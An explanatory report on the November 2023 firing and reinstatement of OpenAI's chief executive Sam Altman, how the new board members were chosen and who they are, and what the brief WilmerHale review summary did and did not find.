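# OpenAI's new board and the law-firm review of Sam Altman's firing

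## What happened in November 2023, and why was a review ordered?

OpenAI is a San Francisco company that builds artificial intelligence systems, including the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board of directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with them. Almost the entire staff threatened to leave. By the following Tuesday night, OpenAI had agreed in principle to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board, and the deal included a plan for an independent investigation. In December, a new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and on 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the firm's findings.

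Because of how OpenAI began, its investors had no vote on whether the chief executive stayed, though investors in most companies of this kind would have had a say.

### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. According to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees opposed a later restructuring, the founders feared what would follow if a company answerable to shareholders, Google in particular, developed AGI first.

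Donors gave $130.5 million, but in March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that it had created a company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money. Investors' profits were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

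By late 2023 the sums were much larger. Microsoft, according to Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, had pledged to invest $13 billion. Several legal entities now stood between the nonprofit and the business, and TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) traces the chain. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., owned a management company, which controlled the for-profit side. A holding company for the nonprofit, employees and investors owned most of the operating business, OpenAI Global, LLC, and Microsoft had a minority economic interest in it. The nonprofit's board sat on top. (OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025; in OpenAI's *Our structure* the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation.)

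In May 2023, six months before he was fired, Altman (2023) wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that each director had to carry out their fiduciary duties, or legal obligations to act in someone else's interest, to further OpenAI's mission. He wrote that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. Microsoft had no board seat. Most directors were independent, meaning broadly that they had no job at the company or financial tie to it that could sway their judgment, and the independent directors held no equity.

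It is not obvious what a duty to humanity requires of a director in practice. After the crisis, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that a director's duty of loyalty usually means avoiding conflicts of interest, but OpenAI's charter declares a primary duty to humanity, while its directors still owe the ordinary duties of nonprofit directors. At the least, the structure allowed a director to accept a loss for investors if the mission required it. Investors could not enforce the duty to humanity. Not for Private Gain explains that this power lay with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets.

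### What the board could do

A board of directors has final authority over a corporation. It appoints a chief executive to run the business from day to day, sets the chief executive's pay, approves the largest decisions, and replaces the chief executive if it loses confidence. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), investors in a venture-backed startup usually take board seats in return for their money, and the board answers to stockholders who are largely those same investors. Shareholders who think a board has made a serious mistake can vote the directors out. Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis that OpenAI's investors had no such vote, which strengthened the board's position.

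Under the nonprofit's bylaws, which OpenAI filed with California's attorney general as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the chief executive served "at the pleasure of the Board". A majority of the directors present at a valid meeting could remove any officer with or without cause, subject to the officer's rights under any employment contract. The directors were also the corporation's only members, and only members could elect or remove directors. A majority of the board could therefore remove a fellow director without cause, and could do so by written consent, without a meeting or warning. OpenAI may have amended these rules before 2023. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* also relied on the bylaws of January 2016 for the majority's right to add and remove directors.

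One clause gave directors full legal protection when they relied in good faith on information from the company's officers. Most boards rely on such information, since outside directors have other jobs and know a company mainly through what its executives tell them. Such a board can't supervise a chief executive well unless the chief executive keeps it well informed.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, who was president and chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three independent directors made up a majority. Below, "prior board" means these four.

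### The firing and the return

The prior board fired Altman on 17 November, without Brockman, its chair. In a short statement on the company's website that day (OpenAI, 2023), the directors wrote that a "deliberative review process" had led them to conclude that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They said this had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. They gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chair but kept him as president; he quit that day. Microsoft, the largest investor, had not expected the firing, according to Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023).

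Weekend talks about bringing Altman back failed. On Sunday night the board hired a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. On Monday OpenAI's employees threatened in an open letter to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. In a passage quoted by Fan and Nguyen, the signatories wrote that the directors' conduct showed they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who was among them, wrote in a public post carried by Fortune (2023) that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do all he could to reunite the company.

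That left three directors holding out against nearly everyone who worked for them. They still had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they would have controlled very little if the staff left. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, and it made the reinstatement official on 29 November. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023) gives that date for both the reinstatement and the new board.

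### The terms of the settlement

OpenAI's first announcement, a short post on the social network X, covered only Altman's return and the names of three directors. The other terms came out through unnamed sources and, a week later, through messages to staff.

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside two newcomers, Bret Taylor as chair and Larry Summers. A source familiar with the outgoing directors' thinking told Axios (*Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO*, 2023) that they saw D'Angelo's seat as one they had kept. Because he stayed, the board that looked into Altman's dismissal would include one person who had voted for it.

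Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's March 2024 article *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. This meant Altman temporarily had no vote on the board that would decide what to do about him.

Altman also accepted an internal investigation, but accounts of what it would examine differed from the start. Shear had first proposed one in a post early on Monday, reprinted by Axios. He wrote that the removal "has been handled very badly" and promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to examine "the entire process leading up to this point" and produce a full report. After the deal, *Sam Altman Returns as OpenAI CEO* (Wodecki, 2023), citing The Verge, described an investigation of Altman's own conduct. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing a source, reported that it would cover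 both Altman and the events behind his removal. When Altman and Taylor wrote to the staff on 29 November, each called it a review of "recent events".

"Recent events" could cover Altman's conduct, the process that led to his firing, or both, and the two messages did not make clear how much weight each would get. An inquiry into his conduct would have to establish whether he misled the directors, while an inquiry into the process would examine the directors at least as closely, including how they reached their decision, whom they consulted, and why they gave so little notice.

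The review's stated purpose had also shifted. Shear wanted to find out what had gone wrong and was ready to push for governance changes based on the findings. Taylor listed the review, under a board committee, among the steps that would "further stabilize" the organisation. Altman hoped that the new directors' work, including the review, would give everyone confidence in OpenAI's stability. Neither Taylor nor Altman mentioned a report. On 8 December Taylor announced that he and Summers made up the committee (the "Special Committee") and that they had chosen WilmerHale.

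### What the public did not know

At that point nobody outside a small circle could say what Altman was supposed to have done. The prior board had accused him of a lack of candour without identifying any false statement he had made or any fact he had held back. It also had not said how long its "deliberative review process" took, what documents the directors had read, or whether they had raised their concerns with Altman before firing him.

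People who had spoken to the directors mostly ruled out explanations for the firing. The day after it, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that it was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in OpenAI's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices", and called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board (Axios, *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says*, 2023). Lightcap's account was second-hand, and he belonged to a management team that had been surprised by the announcement and was already unhappy with the decision. Shear, whom the prior board had hired, said that he had checked the reasoning before he took the job. He wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was completely different, but he did not say what it was. The Philadelphia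 Inquirer's source described a slow erosion of trust and pointed to no serious wrongdoing.

Other accounts described safety as a major issue. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg, according to Fortune, that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to turn the technology into products and how to limit harm to the public. The Economist called the directors' reasons "murky" and suggested they might involve new products and too little concern for safety.

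Shear's denial and Bloomberg's report could both be true, because the directors may have stopped believing what Altman told them about safety, among other things, without disagreeing over any one safety decision. But in November 2023 that was a guess like the others, and even the length of the quarrel was unknown. Sutskever later testified, in a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (May 2026).

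An investigator with access to the directors, Altman and their messages could have settled much of this within months. Readers of Shear's post had reason to expect a full report with the answers.

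## Who are the new directors, and how were they chosen?

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, both new to OpenAI's board, had the job of finding those answers. They got their seats through five days of bargaining among Altman, the directors who had fired him, and Microsoft.

Much of the detail comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping. The case went to trial in spring 2026 and made private text messages and sworn testimony public. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the documents and cautioned that they were a partial record, chosen to support Musk's claims. The messages about board seats are mostly between Altman, Mira Murati and Microsoft's executives, so the directors' side of the talks is harder to follow.

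### Bargaining over the first three seats

The prior board had the legal power to choose the new directors, so Altman could return to a friendlier board only if the people who had fired him voted it in. But most of the staff were threatening to leave, so the prior board could not pick whomever it liked.

*Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) reports that by Sunday 19 November, two days after the firing, Altman was open to returning but wanted existing directors removed. The directors had agreed in principle to step down, but had not yet done so and were vetting possible successors. Several people told the reporters that Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would be on the new board. This was two days before the deal, so Taylor was probably acceptable to both sides early on.

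Adam D'Angelo was meanwhile looking for a compromise. That Sunday night, Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", according to trial exhibits quoted in Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo that it would not work. The board hired Emmett Shear that night instead.

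When the talks resumed, D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley negotiated together. According to a November 2023 press account, reposted by Today in the Markets and based on unnamed people close to the talks, the three directors secured an independent investigation and assurances that Altman would not rejoin the board. He was back on it by March 2024. Altman's backers reportedly wanted directors whom investors would take seriously but who would still look independent enough.

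On Tuesday 21 November Altman still expected a board of five. In a text thread that later became a trial exhibit, Nadella asked whether the plan was still Summers, one other candidate and "you three", which presumably included Altman. Altman replied that Summers was confirmed and the other places were open. Later that day the plan changed to a three-person board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director, and Taylor would handle the investigation into the firing.

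GeekWire describes this as Altman's proposal, but his messages read more as if he were passing on terms. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and that Altman's future would be in Summers's hands. Altman answered that he would accept the arrangement given where things stood, adding "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number. Taylor and Summers later wrote in The Economist that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve.

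This was most likely a compromise between the two sides' demands. It still gave Altman a say in who would investigate him, and judging by Smith's objection, the people in the thread almost certainly understood this.

### Did Microsoft have a veto?

Although Microsoft had no formal role in choosing directors, Altman asked its executives about candidates by name in a message thread. The first public version of the thread hid most of those names, but GeekWire reported them from an unredacted copy when Nadella testified.

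Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Scott had suggested the venture capitalist Bing Gordon before Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because they had ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI.

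Microsoft's executives also proposed candidates. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, a former chief executive of Xerox. Smith suggested two people with Netflix connections, Anne Sweeney and Leslie Kilgore. Scott called Belinda Johnson, Airbnb's former chief operating officer, "great" and listed half a dozen others, mostly from technology companies. He offered to quit Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, though he added that he was not really serious.

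Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. He said the board needed "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

GeekWire called Microsoft's role close to a "shadow veto", and Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence the company had over a nonprofit it did not govern. Nadella testified, GeekWire reported, that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his views. The outcome partly supports both sides. Neither Greene nor Gordon got a seat, but Summers did, despite Smith's doubts. Desmond-Hellmann joined the board less than four months later, though that doesn't prove Nadella was the reason. Microsoft clearly had influence, and Altman would have had good reason to avoid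 bringing back a board that his main backer disliked. The messages don't show that the prior board felt bound by Microsoft's objections, or even knew about all of them.

### Who the first three were

Bret Taylor, who became chair, had spent his career in technology companies. As chair of Twitter, he opposed Elon Musk in a very public fight over Musk's takeover of the company. Meyer (2025) recalled that fight in *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama* when Musk and Altman clashed again. Taylor is also a co-founder of Sierra, an AI company. According to Today in the Markets, he was among those who rallied to Altman's side during the crisis.

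Larry Summers, an economist, had been US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard University. He also sat on the boards of the technology companies Block and Skillsoft, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board*. He had no technical background in AI but was optimistic about it. Fortune (2023) quoted him telling a Stanford audience that spring that there was "no doubt" the benefits would ultimately be very large.

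Bret Taylor and Larry Summers had both been involved before they joined the board. In a message to staff on 29 November, published alongside one from Taylor, Altman thanked them, along with Airbnb's Brian Chesky and the former OpenAI director Will Hurd, for having "put their lives on hold" to support the mission. His thanks suggest that neither man was new to the dispute, though they don't reveal what either thought of the firing.

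D'Angelo, a director since 2018, stayed on the board. Had he left too, the new directors would have had to learn everything about the firing from people outside the boardroom. Both sides could also accept him because he was an established Silicon Valley figure, unlike Toner and McCauley, who were relative outsiders.

Greg Brockman, an Altman ally, testified that he had once supported removing D'Angelo from the board, or at least having him step out of some decisions, over a conflict involving D'Angelo's company, Quora, according to a trial report, *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*. D'Angelo had one of three votes on the new board, but his influence over the review was limited because he was not on the Special Committee.

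### Microsoft's observer seat

The day after the deal, Fortune (2023), citing The Verge's sources, reported that the three initial directors would assemble a larger board, on which both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats. A week later, press reports summarised by Meyer (2023) in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* indicated that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would get a seat.

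Microsoft got a board observer instead of a director, as Altman and Taylor announced on 29 November. An observer can normally attend meetings and read the papers but cannot vote. The role was useful to Microsoft because the board had given it almost no warning of the firing, and its observer would now be present when directors discussed such decisions. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress that an observer was no longer necessary.

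### The March 2024 additions

On 8 March 2024, the day it published the summary of the review, OpenAI added three directors and returned Altman to the board, bringing it to seven members. The company said in its announcement that the three new directors had experience "leading global organizations and navigating complex regulatory environments" (OpenAI, 2024).

Sue Desmond-Hellmann is a physician who ran the Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020. Before that she was chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco, and head of product development at the biotechnology company Genentech, where she helped lead development of the first gene-targeted cancer drugs. She was on Pfizer's board and had previously been on Meta's.

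Nicole Seligman is a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony, where she also ran the American arm. She had advised President Bill Clinton as a partner at the law firm Williams & Connolly. She sat on three public company boards, including Paramount Global's.

Fidji Simo was chief executive and chair of the grocery delivery company Instacart and a director of Shopify. She had previously run the Facebook app, including its news feed and advertising.

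All three were used to running or overseeing large organisations, whereas the previous board's independent directors, apart from D'Angelo, mostly were not. None was a specialist in AI safety. Taylor had promised staff in November that the board's experience would range "from technology to safety to policy", but four months later it still lacked safety experience.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she was concerned that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to a trial report carried by the Piedmont Exedra. Campbell was a witness for Musk, but the directors' published biographies support her claim, at least for the new board's first months.

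### Arrivals and departures since

OpenAI next appointed Paul Nakasone in June 2024. He is a retired US Army general who had led the National Security Agency, and OpenAI cited his expertise in cybersecurity.

Zico Kolter joined the board on 8 August 2024, more than eight months after Toner and McCauley agreed to leave. He directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and works mainly on AI safety and on making AI models harder to mislead or break. OpenAI (2024) said it was strengthening its governance "with expertise in AI safety and alignment" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Kolter also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which he now chairs.

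In January 2025 OpenAI added Adebayo Ogunlesi to its board. He was the chairman of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm that owns assets such as airports and energy companies. OpenAI cited his experience in infrastructure and finance.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that Simo, who oversaw Altman as a director, would become its chief executive of applications and report to him. She started that August. She no longer appears on OpenAI's list of directors. She stepped down from the executive job in July 2026 to recover from a chronic illness, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery* (2026).

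Summers resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, GeekWire reported. His exit, which was unrelated to Altman, left Taylor as the only member of the Special Committee still on the board.

On 21 July 2026, two bankers joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. David Vélez founded Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with more than 135 million customers. Robin Vince runs BNY, a financial services company more than 240 years old, and was previously chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs. The OpenAI Foundation praised their philanthropy and their record of leading global institutions through technological change. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public, possibly as early as 2027. The two explanations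 are compatible, and directors who have run regulated, listed companies would be useful to OpenAI either way.

The newest director, Paul Christiano, has a very different background. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has since worked on testing advanced AI models for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and he attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

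Christiano (2026) explained why he had accepted in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

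### Who sits on the boards now

The December 2026 membership below combines OpenAI's list of directors from before the 2026 appointments with the three people the OpenAI Foundation has announced since.

| Name | Joined | Background | Foundation board | Group board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Technology executive | Chair | Chair |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Technology executive | Director | Director |
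| Sam Altman | Returned March 2024 | OpenAI's chief executive | Director | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Medicine, biotechnology, philanthropy | Director | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Law, media | Director | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Military, cybersecurity | Director | Director |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | AI safety research | Director | Non-voting observer |
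| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Infrastructure investment | Director | Director |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Banking | Director | Director |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Banking | Director | Director |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI alignment research | Director | Non-voting observer |

Nine people therefore vote on both boards, while Kolter and Christiano vote only on the Foundation's. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that the overlap worries AI watchdog groups, because the Foundation is meant to hold the company to its mission. OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would give up voting on Group matters within a year of the October 2025 restructuring. Christiano became the second Foundation-only director about a month before that deadline.

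Half the members of the November 2023 board worked at OpenAI, while Altman is now the only employee among eleven members. The earlier board's three outsiders came from technology and AI policy. Toner had joined in 2021 (Fortune, 2024) and McCauley, who also taught about AI, in 2018, so both had watched Altman at work for years. The board had shrunk earlier in 2023, when it lost members including Shivon Zilis, the mother of several of Musk's children.

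Since then the board has gained people with experience in finance, corporate law, cybersecurity and running very large organisations, which is roughly the "maturity" that Nadella wanted. Such directors would be less likely to dismiss a chief executive without first telling the company's largest investor, or to be surprised by a staff revolt.

OpenAI has regained some of the expertise its board lost. For most of 2024, no director had Toner's specialist knowledge of AI policy or Sutskever's understanding of how the systems work. Kolter and Christiano have since brought back technical expertise, and the Foundation's board is arguably stronger on AI safety than the previous board was. But it still has no researcher who works inside OpenAI, as Sutskever did, so it depends more on management to learn what is happening in the laboratories. Neither Kolter nor Christiano can vote on the Group's board,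 where three of the nine directors come from finance and none is an AI researcher.

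## What was WilmerHale asked to do, and what did it find?

WilmerHale was asked to review the events around 17 November 2023, when the prior board removed Altman and Greg Brockman as directors and dismissed Altman as chief executive. That description comes from a summary of about 400 words that OpenAI published on 8 March 2024. The exact wording matters because the summary is so short and OpenAI released no full report.

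The assignment, as OpenAI described it, covered a set of events and did not include whether Altman should run the company. The lawyers went somewhat further and evaluated management and governance issues that people had raised with the prior board, as well as others they identified themselves. OpenAI did not name any of these issues.

In November it was unclear whether the review would examine Altman's conduct or the directors' decision. Almost every finding in the summary is about what the directors believed, why they acted and how they went about it, and only half a sentence is about Altman's conduct.

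### The lawyers and their evidence

In an 8 December 2023 update to the staff messages from Altman and Taylor, Taylor wrote that the Special Committee had interviewed several leading law firms and selected Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. This account from OpenAI contradicts some later summaries, which wrongly say that Altman chose the firm. Altman had, however, helped negotiate who would sit on the new board.

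The review ran from 8 December to 8 March. The lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the prior board and other witnesses. They also evaluated "various corporate actions", which presumably means formal steps such as board votes. This material should have been enough to reconstruct who told the directors what, and when, if the important conversations left a written record.

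OpenAI wrote that current and former directors and "many" employees cooperated, but it didn't say whether anyone refused. One person WilmerHale interviewed told The Washington Post that the firm had offered no way to share information confidentially. In *OpenAI: The Board Expands* (2024), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the Post's passage and took it as a sign that nobody was looking very hard for wrongdoing. A lack of confidentiality could at least have discouraged employees who still worked for Altman from sharing what they knew.

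The lawyers briefed the Special Committee several times on their progress and conclusions. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), they submitted a report on 8 March, but OpenAI's text mentions only the briefings. The committee, not WilmerHale, released the summary, so the public has only the client's account of the lawyers' conclusions.

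No court tested the findings either. Before the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawyers asked the judge to keep the review from the jury. They argued that OpenAI wanted to use a one-sided summary while limiting the other side's ability to examine the review's scope or independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California largely agreed. Witnesses could testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but defence witnesses could not say that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. The judge wanted to avoid a "mini-trial" on the investigation and did not decide whether its findings were right.

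### A breakdown in trust

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman led to the events of 17 November. On a call with reporters, Taylor described it as "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop.

WilmerHale attributed the firing to a loss of trust without assigning blame for it. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because he misleads them or because they misread honest answers, and the finding fits either case. Helen Toner blamed Altman. She said in May 2024, according to Fortune, that he could always come up with an innocuous-sounding explanation when the board had a concern, and that after years of this, all four directors who fired him had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them. Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary did not explain where the loss of trust came from or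 how it led to a dismissal.

Taylor told reporters that trust had broken down between the prior board and "Sam and Greg", according to the Associated Press. The written summary describes a breakdown with Altman only.

### An accurate account of the directors' reasons

WilmerHale concluded that OpenAI's 17 November statement, which said Altman was "not consistently candid", had "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales".

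That does not confirm that Altman lacked candor, because an account of someone's reasons is accurate if those were the reasons, whether or not they were good ones. If a bank refuses a loan because it believes the applicant has hidden some debts, and tells the applicant so, its explanation is accurate even if the applicant has no debts.

The finding means that the directors really did believe Altman lacked candour and acted for that reason. This counts against the suspicion that candour was a pretext for some other quarrel, and in that respect it favours the prior board. The finding leaves open whether the directors were right about Altman.

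The prior board's statement referred to a "deliberative review process", which fits awkwardly with WilmerHale's finding, elsewhere in the summary, that the directors acted without a full inquiry. Both can be true if the directors discussed their concerns at length among themselves, never formally investigated them, and then moved quickly. WilmerHale's wording allows for this, because the "abridged timeframe" it criticised was for carrying out the decision. Alternatively, the lawyers may have been vouching only for the statement's account of the decision and the reasons for it, not for its description of the board's process.

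### What did not drive the decision

According to the summary, the directors did not fire Altman over concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of their development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners.

This finding is about motive. It explains why four people voted as they did, and it would be true even of a company with serious safety problems, as long as those problems were not why its directors dismissed the chief executive. It would also be true if the company had misled its investors and the directors had never noticed. (The US Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into whether OpenAI had misled investors at the time.)

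The finding is well supported as a statement about motive. Toner had already posted that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI’s work" (Robison, 2023), and Emmett Shear had also ruled out a specific disagreement over safety. People on both sides of the dispute therefore agreed on this, although anonymous sources had told reporters otherwise.

Some of the coverage overstated the finding. The Washington Post wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quoted, that the firm "did not find any problems" with product safety, finances or statements to investors. The summary contains no such finding. To reach one, the lawyers would have had to examine OpenAI's safety practices and accounts, and nothing in the summary indicates that they did.

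Taylor and Summers also overstated the finding. In May 2024 they replied in The Economist to an article by Toner and Tasha McCauley, and a reader posted the key passages under Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* (2024). In the reply, they wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. As proof they quoted the finding about what the decision did not arise from. But that finding covers only whether a safety concern prompted the firing, not whether one would have justified it.

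In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this an attack on a straw man, because the prior board had complained about candour and had never claimed to have acted over an immediate safety issue. Mowshowitz made a similar point about the wording. The concerns that WilmerHale ruled out include statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not statements to the board, which were what the directors had complained about.

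A complaint about candour can also be about safety. At the Musk trial, according to the Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, Musk's expert witness on nonprofit governance, to assume that this was true, and Schizer said that a board cannot accept such conduct. Schizer was not there to establish the facts, but the example shows how a director might lose trust in a chief executive over a safety matter without believing that any product was dangerous. WilmerHale could have classed a case like that as a loss of trust and still written that product safety was not the reason, but the summary is too short to show whether it did.

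### A hurried dismissal

WilmerHale criticized how the directors carried out the firing. They acted on a shortened timetable, did not conduct a full inquiry, and did not give Altman a chance to address their concerns. They also gave key stakeholders no advance notice. OpenAI did not name these stakeholders, but Microsoft, which had not expected the firing, was presumably one of them.

None of this made the dismissal invalid, because the 2017 bylaws did not require the board to show cause. The criticism is of the directors' judgment. A proper inquiry would have given them evidence to show the staff and Microsoft, and a hearing would have let them learn whether Altman had good answers. They had held neither when almost all the staff demanded their resignations three days after the firing.

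The directors might reasonably have objected to the criticism that they gave Altman no hearing, since by Toner's account he had been answering their concerns for years. Mira Murati told her team in March 2024, in a message Mowshowitz reprinted, that she had given individual directors feedback about Altman when they asked for it, and that he already knew all of it. Altman had therefore probably heard many of the individual complaints, but he had no chance to answer them as grounds for dismissing him, which is most likely what WilmerHale meant.

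WilmerHale found that the prior board believed the firing would ease "internal management challenges" and did not expect it to destabilise the company. According to the Associated Press, Taylor told reporters that the review had also concluded that the directors "acted in good faith", though that phrase isn't in the written summary.

The summary doesn't explain what the management challenges were. Shortly before it came out, The New York Times reported that Murati and Ilya Sutskever had each taken complaints about Altman to members of the board in October 2023. It also reported that some directors feared both would leave if nobody dealt with his behaviour. Murati denied having approached the board. If the report was right about the directors' fears, they dismissed Altman partly to keep senior staff, but within days they were close to losing nearly everyone. Mowshowitz doubted that keeping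 senior staff could have been the main reason, since firing Altman was always likely to drive away more people than keeping him.

### Permitted but not required

Finally, WilmerHale found that the prior board "acted within its broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The first half is that the directors had the authority to fire Altman. The bylaws permitted removal without cause, so even a board with rather weak reasons would have had that authority.

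The second half of the finding is that Altman's conduct did not oblige the directors to dismiss him. This is also an easy test for a chief executive to pass, because a board can normally choose to keep an executive who has behaved badly. OpenAI did not say what would have made removal mandatory. The lawyers could have meant a crime, a breach of contract, or behaviour so bad that keeping Altman would have violated the directors' duty to the nonprofit's mission.

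Together, the two halves of the finding mean that the board was allowed to fire Altman but did not have to. They do not settle which choice was wiser. For example, an employer may be entitled, but not required, to dismiss a manager who keeps missing deadlines. Whether dismissal is a good idea depends on how bad the delays are and who could take over.

Several news reports missed this distinction. Deliso (2024), in *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board*, wrote for ABC that WilmerHale had found the removal "wasn't warranted". Gerut wrote in Fortune that the summary absolved the board for firing Altman but also found that it should not have fired him. Both go beyond the summary, since an action can be warranted without being mandatory. The Japan Times (2024) came closer, writing that the review had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". Like the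 summary, that wording leaves room for lesser wrongdoing.

One reader who commented on *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* thought the finding meant that Altman did not lie to the board. The reader argued that lying to the board would presumably mandate removal, so if WilmerHale found that nothing mandated removal, it probably found no evidence of lies. Mowshowitz wrote that a board must consider firing a chief executive who lies about important matters, and must fire one who lies in an attempt to control the board.

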